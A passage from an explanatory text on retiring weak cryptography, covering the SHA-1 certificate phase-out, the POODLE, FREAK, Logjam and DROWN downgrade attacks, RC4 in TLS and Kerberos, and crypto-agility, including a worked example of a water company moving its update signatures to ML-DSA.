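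Judging by Sleevi's figures, the dates seemed to be having little effect. Of the certificates Google recorded for 2012 and 2013, 9.6 percent used SHA-1 and remained valid after the start of 2016. Including 2014 raised the share to about 14 percent. Part of this rise was automatic, because a three-year certificate bought in 2012 expired in 2015 and one bought in 2014 expired in 2017. But CAs were clearly still selling certificates that Windows would reject before they expired.

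### Chrome's graded warnings

Until April 2015, CAs could issue certificates valid for up to 60 months, and after that for up to 39 months. Without earlier pressure, many websites would therefore have had SHA-1 certificates that didn't expire until 2019 or 2020, and all of these would have stopped working in Windows on 1 January 2017. Google decided to give website owners a reason to replace them sooner.

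In September 2014, it announced warnings that depended on when a site's certificate expired and grew stronger with each version of Chrome:

| Chrome version | Expires January–May 2016 | Expires June–December 2016 | Expires in 2017 or later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 39 | No warning | No warning | Lock with a yellow triangle |
| 40 | No warning | Lock with a yellow triangle | Blank page, as for an unencrypted site |
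| 41 | Lock with a yellow triangle | Lock with a yellow triangle | Lock with a red X, and "https" crossed out |

The warnings didn't block the page. The red X reached users one version later than planned, according to ma.ttias.be's *Chrome Version 42 Starts Marking SHA-1 SSL Certificates As Insecure*. A site could avoid all the warnings by switching to SHA-256, or by getting a SHA-1 certificate that expired before 2016, which most CAs would supply for free.

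Several CAs suggested basing the warnings on the date of issue instead, so that existing certificates could stay in use until they expired. Sleevi refused because the CA writes that date into the certificate, and CAs often entered a false one. Some did so for harmless reasons, such as helping visitors whose clocks were slightly wrong, and others did so to avoid browser checks.

#### The CAs' objections

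The CAs said they supported the move to SHA-256 but objected to the timetable. Entrust's *Google is sun setting SHA 1 in upcoming Chrome releases* (2014) contrasted the three years' notice Microsoft had given with Google's two to six months. A participant from Verizon described a bank where 40 to 50 certificate administrators and up to 200 server administrators replaced 35,000 certificates over a year. Chrome's schedule gave them about two months, which meant six times their normal workload. Many retailers also banned changes to their servers from late October to mid-February.

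Kirk Hall of the security company Trend Micro argued that warning users about certificates that met every current rule was "crying wolf". He and others noted that google.com still used SHA-1. Google replaced its certificates every three months, but most of its critics' customers could not replace theirs that often.

Sleevi answered that the CAs had known about the plan since February. The minutes of that month's meeting only partly support him. He had told the CAs that Chrome might show less confidence in SHA-1 sites, and that browser makers would act on their own if the Forum could not agree, but he had given no dates.

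Symantec, a large CA, had a stronger objection. It said the industry had recently replaced 1,024-bit RSA certificates by an agreed date, without browser warnings or widespread trouble. Sleevi saw that change differently, because Mozilla had been trying to remove 1,024-bit certificates for five years and some CAs still couldn't reach all their customers.

### Ballot 118

Ben Wilson of the CA DigiCert had circulated a first draft of a Forum rule in February 2014 that would have banned SHA-1 signatures from 2016, in line with Microsoft's date. *SHA1 Deprecation Ballot* (Wilson, 2014) contains a later draft and a discussion in which Wilson asked what would happen if Microsoft's review found that some "Application X" needed more time. Sleevi replied that a hypothetical application was no reason to delay everyone, and that browser makers could handle real cases individually.

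The Forum approved the rule only on 16 October 2014, six weeks after Google announced its warnings. CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot 118* (2014) lists 23 CAs and all four participating browser makers in favour. SECOM Trust Systems, a Japanese CA, cast the only vote against.

Ballot 118 banned CAs from issuing new SHA-1 certificates to websites and subordinate CAs starting on 1 January 2016. From 16 January 2015, it also advised them not to issue SHA-1 website certificates that expired after 1 January 2017. The stated reason was that software makers had announced the end of SHA-1 support. Microsoft had already imposed the 2016 date, but the ballot made it a rule for every CA, so none had to fear losing customers to a competitor that kept issuing SHA-1 certificates.

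### The end of issuance

By May 2015, certificates using SHA-2, the family of hash functions that includes SHA-256, outnumbered those using SHA-1. Five months later, Netcraft still found nearly a million SHA-1 certificates in use. CAs had issued more than 120,000 of them that year, but only 3,900 of those were valid beyond the start of 2017. Chrome's warnings and the Forum's advice probably had some influence on what customers bought, but they had much less effect on neglected websites. About 256,000 SHA-1 certificates were still valid beyond the start of 2017, roughly as many as in February 2014.

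The ban on new SHA-1 certificates was nearly delayed for a few very large customers. In October 2015 Symantec proposed allowing them new certificates throughout 2016, with support from Entrust, Trend Micro and Microsoft, which had set the original date. Then Stevens, Karpman and Peyrin published their 2015 attack, which gave a much lower estimate of the cost of a full collision. Symantec and its supporters withdrew the proposal on 12 October.

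The same research led browser makers to consider an earlier final deadline. *SHA-1 Deprecation Update* (Pflug, 2015) mentioned June 2016 for Windows, and *An update on SHA-1 certificates in Chrome* (Garron and Benjamin, 2015) mentioned July 2016 for Chrome. Both companies still waited until 2017, so the new attack prevented an extension but did not make anyone finish early.

### Users of old devices

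Some devices could not process SHA-256, including computers with early versions of Windows XP and phones with early versions of Android. Facebook's security chief, Alex Stamos, estimated that they accounted for 3 to 7 percent of browsers in use, disproportionately in developing countries, according to The Register (2015). Cloudflare, a company that delivers web pages for other sites, measured 1.69 percent of connections. Its chief executive, Matthew Prince, estimated that this represented about 37 million people, SecurityWeek reported. People whose devices could not make a secure connection would either lose access to a site or have to use it without encryption.

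Both companies used servers that sent a SHA-1 certificate to old browsers and a SHA-256 certificate to newer ones. To keep doing this, they needed to be able to get SHA-1 certificates after 2015, so they asked the Forum to create a special category of certificate. Only sites that also supported SHA-256 would qualify, the certificates would have serial numbers with more randomness, and the category would end in March 2019, according to SecurityWeek. Random serial numbers make it much harder to prepare a collision, as the RapidSSL attack on MD5 had shown.

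Under the proposal, CAs would still have signed SHA-1 requests in a year when ordinary browsers accepted older SHA-1 certificates. In early 2016, Chrome began blocking SHA-1 certificates issued after 2015, but this constrained only CAs, because a forger could use a chosen-prefix collision to backdate a harmful certificate to 2014.

The Forum did not add the new category. Cloudflare got SHA-1 certificates another way, and participants in a discussion on Mozilla's bug tracker traced them to Comodo, one of the largest CAs. Comodo issued them under a root certificate that Firefox had stopped trusting. Old devices still accepted the root because they never received that change, while users of current Firefox versions were not exposed to forgeries under it. Within months, Cloudflare had served SHA-1 certificates more than 500 billion times, according to Cloudflare's *TLS certificate optimization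 technical details*.

In November 2016 Facebook stopped serving SHA-1 certificates and saw "no measurable impact", SecurityWeek reported. This suggests that the proposal's three extra years were far more than Facebook needed. The estimate of 3 to 7 percent could still have been right, because people had replaced many old devices in the meantime.

### Payment terminals, network appliances and WoSign

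Wilson's "Application X" appeared in February 2016, when Worldpay, a payment processor, needed new SHA-1 certificates for card terminals that could not use anything newer. Mozilla allowed Symantec to issue nine, according to SecurityWeek. Because these terminals relied on the same CAs as browsers, an exception for shops created a risk for everyone on the web.

The PKI Consortium's *2017* describes how CAs later solved such cases with private root certificates, which customers install on their own devices. Browsers do not trust these roots, so if an attacker forges a certificate under one, only those devices are at risk.

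Mozilla also had to reverse its first block on SHA-1, which rejected newly issued certificates starting in Firefox 43. It restored support in January 2016 after seeing how the block affected users. Mozilla's *Security/CryptoEngineering/SHA-1* attributes the trouble to network appliances that intercept all of a user's connections and present their own certificates. If an appliance signs those certificates with SHA-1, blocking SHA-1 cuts the user off from every secure site.

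WoSign, a Chinese CA that had voted for Ballot 118, broke the rule. In 2016 investigators caught it backdating new SHA-1 certificates so that they would appear to predate the ban. Sleevi had described this weakness two years earlier, when he refused to base Chrome's warnings on the date of issue. WoSign had also bought another CA, StartCom, without telling browser makers.

Mozilla investigated using Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs where anyone can look up the certificates that CAs have issued. It then stopped trusting new certificates from both companies, and Apple and Google reached similar conclusions. A CA's certificates are worth little without browsers' trust, so the penalty was far greater than the profit on a few SHA-1 certificates. Google also announced that from October 2017 Chrome would reject new certificates that were not in the logs, a requirement that makes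 false dates much harder to hide.

### Rejection in 2017

By the time browsers rejected SHA-1 altogether, few sites still used it:

| Date | What was counted | SHA-1 share |
|---|---|---|
| November 2013 | Certificates issued worldwide | Over 98% |
| May 2015 | Certificates in use | Just under half |
| December 2015 | 200,000 popular sites | About 16% |
| May 2016 | SHA-1 use seen by Firefox | 3.5% |
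| October 2016 | SHA-1 use seen by Firefox | 0.8% |
| January 2017 | 13 million certificates in use | 1.0% |
| February 2017 | Web traffic affected by Firefox's block | Well under 0.1% |

The December 2015 figure comes from a survey cited by the PKI Consortium (2016), and the two Firefox figures for 2016 come from Mozilla's *Phasing Out SHA-1 on the Public Web* (2016). The rows are not strictly comparable because counts of certificates weight a forgotten site the same as a busy one, while shares of traffic mostly reflect large sites, which tended to switch first.

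The security company Venafi found SHA-1 certificates on 35 percent of 11 million websites in late 2016, according to InfoQ's *Google, Microsoft, and Mozilla Urge Site Operators to Replace SHA–1 Certificates*. That figure is far higher than the other published measurements. AffirmTrust's *SHA-1 Deprecation 2017*, for example, puts the share of certificates online in November 2016 at 2.5 percent.

Google planned to end support for publicly trusted SHA-1 certificates with Chrome 56 at the end of January 2017, and Microsoft scheduled its block in Edge and Internet Explorer for 14 February. Mozilla, more careful than it had been a year earlier, tested its block on some users of a trial version from November 2016, then extended it gradually from January. Mozilla's *The end of SHA-1 on the Public Web* (2017) announced that the block would reach all Firefox users on 24 February, the day after CWI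 and Google published the first SHA-1 collision. Firefox and Microsoft's browsers continued to accept SHA-1 certificates under roots that users or companies had installed themselves.

### The last SHA-1 signatures

Ballot 118 banned new SHA-1 certificates but did not require CAs to revoke old ones. Twelve years later, some subordinate CAs still had unexpired certificates with SHA-1 signatures. Some CAs also used SHA-1 to sign certificate revocation lists, which software uses to identify certificates that are no longer valid.

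In January 2026 the Forum voted to end both practices. CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC097* (2026) records 26 CAs and four browser makers in favour and none against. SECOM, which had opposed the 2014 ballot, voted yes. From 15 September 2026, CAs had to revoke the remaining subordinate certificates and could no longer sign new revocation lists with SHA-1. They may still use SHA-1 to compute certain identifiers that an older standard requires, because nobody relies on those as signatures. The Forum made a similar change for email certificates later in the year.

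The major browsers had rejected SHA-1 website certificates for nine years by then, so the vote probably made little difference to web users. It mattered more for other software that trusts the same CAs and may check signatures less strictly.

### Why the withdrawal succeeded

Evidence of attacks did little by itself to get SHA-1 removed from web certificates. Eight years after the first published attack, almost every new certificate still used SHA-1. Researchers produced the first collision when browsers had nearly finished removing it. The evidence had more influence once there was a deadline and people could use the evidence to argue for keeping it, as when Symantec withdrew its request for an extension.

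The effect of Chrome's warnings is harder to isolate. SHA-2 overtook SHA-1 within about eight months of Google's announcement, but the disclosure of Heartbleed in April 2014 had already sped up the change. Heartbleed was a bug in widely used encryption software that exposed the private keys of many websites. Around half a million certificates needed replacing, and many CAs were already using SHA-256 for new ones. Symantec's example of 1,024-bit RSA also suggests that an agreed date can work without warnings, at least when CAs believe it will hold.

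They believed it because browser makers could refuse the certificates. Facebook, for example, had planned to stop accepting SHA-1 connections from apps on 1 October 2015, but when developers asked for more time, it gave them until the end of December, according to Facebook's *Update on Transition to SHA 2* (2015). It chose that date because Chrome and other browsers would begin rejecting SHA-1 certificates afterwards. The remote-login protocol SSH has no equivalent of the browser makers, and many of its servers still used SHA-1 signatures in 2020.

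But browser makers could use this power only when few people would suffer. Mozilla backed down twice in early 2016 when the harm to users looked too great. The dates, the warnings and the ban on new certificates reduced the number of affected sites until a complete block did little harm.

Three things also made SHA-1 easier to remove from the web. Only about 12 organisations had issued 92 percent of the SHA-1 certificates that would still be valid in 2016, so browser makers knew whom to pressure. SHA-256 already worked in more than 98 percent of browsers, and a replacement certificate was usually free.

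## Downgrade attacks and the cost of keeping old algorithms

Web servers and browsers kept old encryption methods and old versions of TLS for years so that they could still connect to software that supported nothing newer. Many engineers considered this harmless, because two modern programs would normally choose a better option. Between 2014 and 2016, researchers published four attacks that used these old options against people with modern software. Three of them, POODLE, FREAK and Logjam, are downgrade attacks, which make two parties use an algorithm or protocol version weaker than the best one they both support. The fourth, DROWN, works without changing the victim's connection.

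### How a browser and a server choose their encryption

TLS is the successor to SSL, which Netscape designed in the 1990s. SSL 2.0 appeared in 1995, SSL 3.0 in 1996 and TLS 1.0 in 1999. A connection in any version up to TLS 1.2 starts with a negotiation called a handshake. Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, describe how it works from SSL 3.0 onwards:

1. The browser sends a random number and a list of the cipher suites it supports. A cipher suite is a combination of algorithms, including one for agreeing on a key and one for encrypting the data. The browser also states the newest protocol version it can use.
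2. The server chooses a version and a suite, and replies with its choice, its own random number and its certificate.
3. The two sides agree on a secret key, using the method in the chosen suite.
4. Each side sends a "Finished" message, which contains a code computed from the secret key and all the handshake messages it has seen. If someone altered a message on the way, the codes don't match and the connection ends.

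The first two messages are unprotected because the two sides don't have a key yet, so an attacker between them can delete the strong suites from the browser's list. The Finished messages are supposed to expose this afterwards, but the key that protects them comes from the key exchange the attacker has just weakened. An attacker who can break that exchange while the connection is still open can forge the Finished messages too. The check is therefore only as strong as the weakest key exchange an attacker can trick both sides into accepting.

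### Four attacks on old options

The table gives the share of HTTPS servers (web servers that offer encrypted connections) exposed to each attack when researchers announced it. The POODLE figures come from Censys' *The POODLE attack and tracking SSLv3 deployment* and from scan data that zakird (2014) posted as *SSLv3 Support*. Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2015) tracked FREAK, Adrian and colleagues measured Logjam, and Aviram, Schinzel and colleagues measured the DROWN attack in *DROWN* (2016).

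| Attack | Old feature | Why it remained | All HTTPS servers | Servers with browser-trusted certificates | HTTPS sites in the top million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| POODLE (2014) | SSL 3.0 | Old systems and faulty servers | 95.9% | 98.2% | 96.9% |
| FREAK (2015) | Export-grade RSA | Compatibility with 1990s software | 26.3% | 36.7% | 9.6% |
| Logjam (2015) | Export-grade Diffie–Hellman | Compatibility with 1990s software | Not given | 4.9% | 8.4% |
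| DROWN (2016) | SSL 2.0 | Permissive settings, especially for email, and a software bug | 33% | 22% | 25% |

The rows measure slightly different things. The POODLE figures cover every server that accepted SSL 3.0, although the attack also requires a particular type of cipher. The DROWN figures include servers that did not accept SSL 2.0 themselves. The Logjam paper's introduction gives 3.4 percent of servers with trusted certificates, but its detailed counts fit the 4.9 percent in the table.

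#### POODLE

POODLE got around the handshake's protection without first breaking any cryptography. Some faulty servers dropped the connection when a browser offered a new version of TLS, so browsers retried with older versions. Google's *This POODLE bites* (2014) explains that an attacker who can make connections fail can therefore push a browser down to SSL 3.0. The last retry is a fresh handshake in which the browser itself asks for SSL 3.0, so the Finished messages match. The attacker then exploits a flaw in SSL 3.0 to read parts of the encrypted traffic, such as a login cookie.

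SSL 3.0 was nearly 18 years old in 2014. *This POODLE Bites* (Möller, Duong and Kotowicz, 2014) attributes its survival to software makers who wanted to keep old systems working and give users a smooth experience. In zakird's sample of servers with trusted certificates, 98.2 percent accepted SSL 3.0, but only 0.3 percent supported nothing newer. Censys noted that these few servers were keeping browser makers from removing the protocol.

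### Export-grade encryption

In the 1990s, the US limited exports of strong cryptography, so the designers of SSL included deliberately weak "export-grade" suites, with 40-bit cipher keys and 512-bit public keys, to let American servers communicate with browsers sold abroad. The government loosened the rules in 2000, according to Heninger's *The legacy of export-grade cryptography in the 21st century*. TLS 1.0, released a year earlier, still included the export suites, and many servers continued to accept them long after the legal reason for them had gone.

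Computers had become much faster by 2015. Factoring a 512-bit RSA key had been a major research project in 1999, but it now took about seven hours and cost $100 on rented Amazon computers, according to Princeton CITP's *FREAK Attack* (2015).

#### FREAK

In FREAK, the attacker changes the browser's request so that it asks for export-grade RSA. The server replies with a 512-bit key. The browser should reject this key, because it asked for ordinary RSA, but bugs in several TLS libraries made browsers accept it. Internet Explorer, Safari, and Chrome on Android and Mac were among those affected. Seven hours of factoring is too long to hold up one connection, but servers typically used the same export key until they restarted. An attacker could factor the key once and use the result for every later connection until the restart.

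The US government had insisted on weak keys, and the NSA's own website was vulnerable. Cryptography Engineering's *Attack of the week* (2015) first reported that 5.2 percent of sites with trusted certificates still accepted export RSA, then corrected the figure to 36.7 percent. Most of these sites appeared to belong to content distribution networks such as Akamai, which deliver web pages for other companies.

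By about 10 March, a week after the announcement, the share had dropped to 6.5 percent. Among the top million sites, it fell only from 9.6 to 8.5 percent. This is probably because a few large networks could protect millions of servers by changing their settings, while most other sites depended on their own administrators.

#### Logjam

Logjam does the same to Diffie–Hellman, a method for agreeing on a secret over a public connection. The browser and server use a public prime p and a public number g. The browser picks a secret number a and sends gᵃ mod p, the remainder when gᵃ is divided by p. The server picks a secret number b and sends gᵇ mod p. Both can then calculate the shared secret, gᵃᵇ mod p, but an eavesdropper would first have to find a or b, which is a discrete logarithm problem.

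In TLS 1.2 and earlier, the server signs the Diffie–Hellman parameters p and g, its public value and the two random numbers, but not the name of the chosen cipher suite. An attacker can therefore request export-grade Diffie–Hellman from the server and tell the browser that the server chose ordinary Diffie–Hellman. The browser receives a 512-bit prime with a valid signature and accepts it as the server's normal choice.

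Most of the work of finding b depends only on the prime, so an attacker can do it in advance. Adrian and colleagues spent a week on each of two primes, and could then break a connection in about a minute. Those two primes came with common server software, and 92 percent of the vulnerable servers used one of them. Logjam affected fewer servers than FREAK, but each connection took far less computation to break. It also needed no bug in the browser, so browsers could defend against it only by refusing short primes.

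Refusing 512-bit primes solved the immediate problem. But Adrian and colleagues estimated that a government could plausibly do the same preparatory work for a 1,024-bit prime, the size most servers then used for ordinary connections. One such computation would let it eavesdrop on 18 percent of popular HTTPS sites without interfering with any connection.

### How SSL 2.0 endangered people who never used it

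SSL 2.0 was "designed, deployed, and deprecated" in 1995 (Adrian, 2016, *A Retrospective on the Use of Export Cryptography*). David Wagner and Bruce Schneier predicted in 1996 that attacks on it would stop mattering once servers no longer accepted it. Twenty years later, Aviram and colleagues found that 17 percent of HTTPS servers still accepted it. Modern browsers had dropped SSL 2.0, so an attacker couldn't downgrade them to it, and leaving it enabled on servers seemed to put only very old software at risk.

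DROWN avoids this obstacle because the attacker makes the SSL 2.0 connections himself. It works if a server uses the same RSA key for SSL 2.0 and for TLS:

1. The attacker records about 1,000 modern TLS connections in which the browser encrypted a secret with the server's RSA key.
2. He sends altered copies of these encrypted secrets to the server over SSL 2.0, in about 40,000 connections. RSA allows this because anyone can multiply an encrypted number by a number of their choice without decrypting it.
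3. The server's replies reveal which altered copies decrypt to a correctly formatted message. SSL 2.0's 40-bit export keys are short enough to search, which reveals part of each such message.
4. By combining these parts, the attacker recovers the secret from one of the recorded connections and can read everything sent over it.

The computation took less than eight hours on Amazon's servers and cost $440. Decrypting one connection in a thousand may be enough, since a single decrypted login can give away an account. A bug in some versions of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, allowed a faster attack that took under a minute on one processor core, quick enough to impersonate a website while the visitor waits.

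Daniel Bleichenbacher had discovered this kind of attack in 1998, and servers already had a defence against it. When a server received a badly formatted message, it continued with a random decoy key instead of reporting an error. In SSL 2.0, this defence let an attacker tell whether a message was valid by sending it twice and comparing the replies. A valid message produced the same key both times, while an invalid one produced two different decoys.

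About 11.4 million HTTPS servers were exposed, but only 6 million of them accepted SSL 2.0. The others shared a key with a server that did, often a mail server. Email software commonly falls back to sending messages unencrypted, so administrators let mail servers accept almost any encryption, assuming weak encryption is better than none. That makes sense for email alone, but if the mail server shares a key with a website, the website's visitors are also at risk.

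Some administrators probably believed they had already turned off SSL 2.0, but another OpenSSL bug let a client force the use of cipher suites that the server's settings had disabled. Visitors could not notice any of this, and browser makers had no practical way to protect them.

### RC4

Ron Rivest designed the RC4 cipher in 1987. It produces a stream of random-looking bytes from a key and combines each one with a byte of the message using XOR. The algorithm was meant to be secret, but someone published it in 1994. In 2001, Itsik Mantin and Adi Shamir showed that the second byte of the stream is zero about 1 time in 128, twice as often as it should be.

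Adding zero leaves a message byte unchanged, so the second encrypted byte matches the original about twice as often as it takes any other value. If a browser sends the same message over many connections with different keys, an eavesdropper can find that byte by counting which value occurs most often. Later researchers found similar biases at many other positions, including those where login cookies appear.

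RC4 remained popular because it was fast and because attacks such as POODLE affect only block ciphers. *SSL/TLS survey of 435987 websites from Alexa's top 1 million*, conducted after POODLE, found that 86 percent of sites accepted RC4 and nearly 16 percent preferred it, but only 0.8 percent offered no other cipher.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the internet's technical standards, banned RC4 from TLS in February 2015, 14 years after Mantin and Shamir's result. Its RFC 7465 forbids browsers from offering RC4 and servers from choosing it. A server must end the connection if the browser offers only RC4.

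#### RC4 in Windows networks

The ban didn't apply to Kerberos, the protocol that many organisations use for logins on Windows networks. A server called a domain controller issues tickets that give users access to services such as a database. It encrypts each ticket with a key derived from the service account's password. In an attack called Kerberoasting, someone who has taken over one ordinary user's account requests a ticket and tests password guesses against it on their own computer.

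Guessing passwords takes much less computation with the RC4 option because it turns a password into a key with one fast hash, while the AES option repeats a hash thousands of times. RC4's biases matter little here.

Microsoft had made RC4 the default in Windows 2000. According to Maruccia, in *Microsoft will soon deprecate the insecure RC4 encryption algorithm*, its developers worked for more than a decade on removing it, and meanwhile patched the worst problems and made Windows prefer AES. US Senator Ron Wyden described the situation as "gross cybersecurity negligence". Microsoft's *How to manage Kerberos KDC usage of RC4* (2026) sets out the final steps:

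| Updates released from | Change |
|---|---|
| 13 January 2026 | Domain controllers log warnings about RC4 use that will stop working, and administrators can apply the new rules early |
| 14 April 2026 | Accounts without a setting of their own use AES by default, but administrators can undo the change |
| July 2026 | Administrators can no longer undo the change |

Microsoft's *Enforcement phase for Kerberos RC4 protections begins* (2026) confirmed the last step on 14 July. RC4 is now off only by default, although Microsoft describes this step as completing the transition away from it. Administrators can still enable RC4 for individual accounts or a whole network. If they enable it for the network, the domain controller logs a warning that, according to Microsoft's guide, "will NEVER turn into an error". Microsoft left these settings for other companies' devices. Some of these can't use AES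 tickets, and Microsoft's own tools may fail to detect them.

Microsoft's new default may not last long either, because it combines AES with HMAC-SHA-1, which NIST's 2024 draft would disallow after 2030.

### Removing old options

Aviram and colleagues argue for removing obsolete cryptography before anyone finds a practical attack. Software makers usually wait for an attack, because removal breaks old systems, and then drop one algorithm at a time. This delay helps attackers. Sweet32, the 2016 attack on Triple DES, also depended on servers that still accepted the old cipher. The surveys of SSL 3.0 and RC4 strengthen the case for removal, because nearly every server accepted the old option to support a small minority of clients. Removal still cuts those clients off, and server scans don't show how many old browsers and devices depend on the option.

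Turning an option off can fail, as the OpenSSL bug showed. After DROWN, OpenSSL's developers changed the library so that nobody could configure a server in a vulnerable way.

The IETF went further with TLS 1.3, published in 2018, which leaves out RC4, the export suites and the RSA key exchange that DROWN exploits, and limits Diffie–Hellman to a short list of strong options. The server also signs the whole handshake up to that point, including the browser's list and its own choice, so an attacker can't change either one the way Logjam does.

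Most TLS 1.3 servers still accept TLS 1.2, so an attacker could try to force a connection to use the older version. To prevent this, a TLS 1.3 server that agrees to an older version ends its random number with a fixed eight-byte marker. A browser that supports TLS 1.3 closes the connection if it receives the marker. With Diffie–Hellman in TLS 1.2, the server signs its random number, so an attacker can't remove the marker without invalidating the signature. The old RSA key exchange has no such signature, so the marker doesn't reliably protect it.

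TLS 1.3 also doesn't protect a server that uses the same key for older versions. Aviram and colleagues cite work by Tibor Jager and others, who used a server's support for RSA key exchange in older versions to attack the proposed TLS 1.3, even though it had no RSA key exchange. Upgrading is therefore safest when the server also drops the older versions.

In March 2021, the IETF's RFC 8996 deprecated TLS 1.0 and 1.1. "Deprecated" is stricter here than in NIST's usage, because the RFC forbids negotiating either version. By then few popular sites needed them. The SSL Store's *Nearly 21% of the world’s top 100,000 websites still aren’t using HTTPS*, written before the ban, reports that about 77,000 of the top 100,000 sites supported TLS 1.2 or 1.3, while fewer than 2,300 had only older versions. The same survey found 24 sites that accepted SSL 2.0 but not SSL 3.0.

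## Crypto-agility, or designing for replacement

Obsolete options such as SSL 2.0 and RC4 lasted so long partly because nobody could remove them without breaking something. Crypto-agility is the ability to replace a system's cryptographic algorithms without rebuilding the system. *Guidelines for Cryptographic Algorithm Agility and Selecting Mandatory-to-Implement Algorithms* (RFC 7696; Housley, 2015) advises designers of internet protocols. *Considerations for Achieving Crypto Agility* (Barker, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a NIST white paper, extends the advice to whole organisations and their hardware. NIST issued an updated edition in June 2026. Housley helped write both documents, so they don't count as independent opinions where they agree.

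### What must be in place first

An organisation needs to know where it uses an algorithm before it can replace it. A cryptographic inventory lists the systems that use cryptography, with their algorithms, key lengths, software and hardware, and the data they protect. Without an inventory, an organisation can easily miss a system, as Microsoft did with the licensing service that Flame's makers exploited.

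Messages, files and certificates need labels that identify the algorithm the recipient should use. If a protocol has no such labels, its designers have to issue a new version to change the algorithm. Some protocols label each algorithm separately, and others label whole combinations, called cipher suites. With four key exchanges, three signature schemes and five ciphers, a designer needs 12 separate labels, or 60 suite labels to cover every combination. With separate labels, however, every program has to determine which combinations are acceptable.

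The two documents differ on whether a label should include the length of a public key. Barker and colleagues write that omitting the length makes it easier to move away from short keys. Housley writes that omitting it makes longer keys easier to introduce, but that including it makes short keys easier to abandon. The Logjam attack supports Housley's point about short keys, because browsers accepted a 512-bit prime under a label that set no length.

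Applications should also leave encryption details to a separate library, which they call through a fixed interface. Barker and colleagues cite AES-GCM and AES-CCM, two ways of using AES that encrypt data and detect tampering. A well-designed interface lets a program use either one with the same calls. An administrator can set a policy in the library that blocks encryption with Triple DES but still allows decryption of old files, which is how NIST's legacy use works in practice.

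The replacement has to be ready before the old algorithm fails. S/MIME, a standard for secure email, introduced AES in 2004 and made it mandatory in 2010. Ideally, Housley writes, each protocol would require two independent algorithm suites, so that a second is already widely available if someone breaks the first. He also describes how a standard can give programmers notice by marking an algorithm "MUST-", which means that software has to support it now but programmers should expect its status to be lowered later.

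Finally, somebody needs the authority to order the switch, even if it cuts some users off. Browser makers had this power over web certificates. For US federal agencies, the White House's Office of Management and Budget gave the order in June 2026 in *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography*. Within an organisation, Barker and colleagues recommend putting one official in charge and turning the policy into settings that software can apply automatically.

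### Replacing a signature algorithm step by step

Imagine a water company whose equipment installs only software that the company has signed. It uses RSA with a 3,072-bit key and wants to change to ML-DSA, a signature standard that is meant to resist quantum computers. Its inventory shows five places where the change matters:

| Part of the system | What it does | How to change it |
|---|---|---|
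| Office software | Prepares updates and checks signatures | Ordinary software update |
| Hardware security module | Stores the company's private key and signs with it | New firmware or a new device |
| Engineers' smart cards | Sign the approval of each update | New cards |
| Pump controllers | Check signatures before installing updates | Update over the network |
| Old sensors | Check signatures with code fixed at the factory | Impossible |

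The company could then proceed as follows:

1. It changes the format of its update files. An RSA signature of this size takes 384 bytes and an ML-DSA signature takes 2,420, so the files need a larger signature field as well as a label for the algorithm. Over a radio link that carries 1,200 bits a second, sending the signature takes 16 seconds instead of less than three.
2. It upgrades or replaces the hardware security module, creates an ML-DSA key inside it, and gives the engineers new cards. It also sets up a separate root certificate for ML-DSA, so that it can later retire the RSA root simply by issuing nothing more under it.
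3. It sends the pump controllers an update with the ML-DSA code and the new public key. It has to sign this update with RSA, because the controllers can't check anything else yet.
4. It puts both signatures on every update and has the controllers report which one they checked.
5. When all the controllers report ML-DSA, it sends an update that makes them reject RSA. The office software can still check RSA signatures on archived files.

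The third step has to happen while RSA is still secure. If attackers can already forge RSA signatures, they can send the controllers an update containing their own public key. The fifth step matters just as much, because as long as a controller accepts either signature, an attacker needs to forge only the weaker one.

The sensors will accept RSA for as long as they are in use. Barker and colleagues suggest protecting such equipment with a gateway, a separate device that handles modern cryptography for it. Here the gateway would check the ML-DSA signature and pass the update to the sensor. The company would have to keep its RSA key to sign these updates, and an attacker who got past the gateway or reached a sensor in person could still install forged software. The alternative is to replace the sensors.

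Barker and colleagues recommend that future devices with fixed code use the most conservative algorithm available, since it has to last as long as the device. NIST's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2017), which the agency keeps up to date, lists a second signature standard besides ML-DSA. It relies on hash functions instead of lattices, so an advance in attacking lattices would not necessarily affect it.

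Identity systems have the same problem on a much larger scale. The US government's property and purchasing agency, GSA (2026), reports that a working group on modernising federal identity systems, including for post-quantum cryptography, first met in August 2026 with 40 participants from 17 agencies.

### The case for a single fixed suite

Critics of agility object that every additional algorithm is something else that can go wrong. Programs rarely run the code for unpopular algorithms, so bugs there can go unnoticed. Administrators have to choose between options they may not understand, and negotiation makes downgrade attacks possible. Housley accepts much of this. He notes that after BEAST, an attack on TLS, many sites used their ability to change algorithms to switch from modern ones to older and clearly weaker ones.

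WireGuard is a protocol for virtual private networks, which carry encrypted traffic between computers over the internet. It avoids negotiation by using one fixed suite of algorithms, including the ChaCha20 cipher and an elliptic-curve key exchange. An attacker can't trick two computers into using a weaker suite, because WireGuard doesn't have one. If one of the algorithms fails, the developers have to issue a new version of the protocol and every user has to install it.

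Housley warns that the simplicity of a single suite can mislead designers. The first Wi-Fi standard offered only one encryption method, WEP, and many other details of the protocol depended on it. WEP proved weak, and replacing it took a great deal of work. Swapping one algorithm for another in WireGuard would be easier, but its developers would still have to get the new version onto every machine.

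That is much harder when different people control the two ends of a connection. According to Housley, the change from SHA-1 to SHA-256 took more than five years from specification to widespread use, even though the technical work was fairly quick. Many software makers added SHA-256 only in their next major release, and some consumer devices never received an update. Infrastructure providers refused to switch until all their potential customers could switch too. Medical and safety equipment may also need new certification before anyone can install an update.

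A single suite may not be right for every device either. Many small devices have hardware for AES-CCM, while AES-GCM works better on fast machines that can process several blocks at once. Email senders also can't negotiate with a recipient who is offline, so S/MIME programs exchange in advance lists of the algorithms they accept.

Issuing a new version also doesn't remove the choice between algorithms if the old version has to keep working. A server that accepts both versions gives an attacker a chance to force connections onto the old one, as POODLE showed with SSL 3.0. WireGuard's approach therefore works best for a company that runs both ends of its network and can update them within days. A public website can't make its visitors update that quickly, which is why Facebook and Cloudflare served two kinds of certificate for a time.

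For the web, the better answer seems to be a short list of strong options and a negotiation that attackers can't alter, as in TLS 1.3. Housley likewise wants few mandatory algorithms, and tells software makers to measure which options people use and remove the rest. He accepts weak algorithms for some connections that would otherwise have no encryption, as long as those algorithms don't help downgrade attacks. A few months later, the DROWN attack, which reached websites through permissive mail servers, showed how hard that condition is to check.

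### Why unused flexibility stops working

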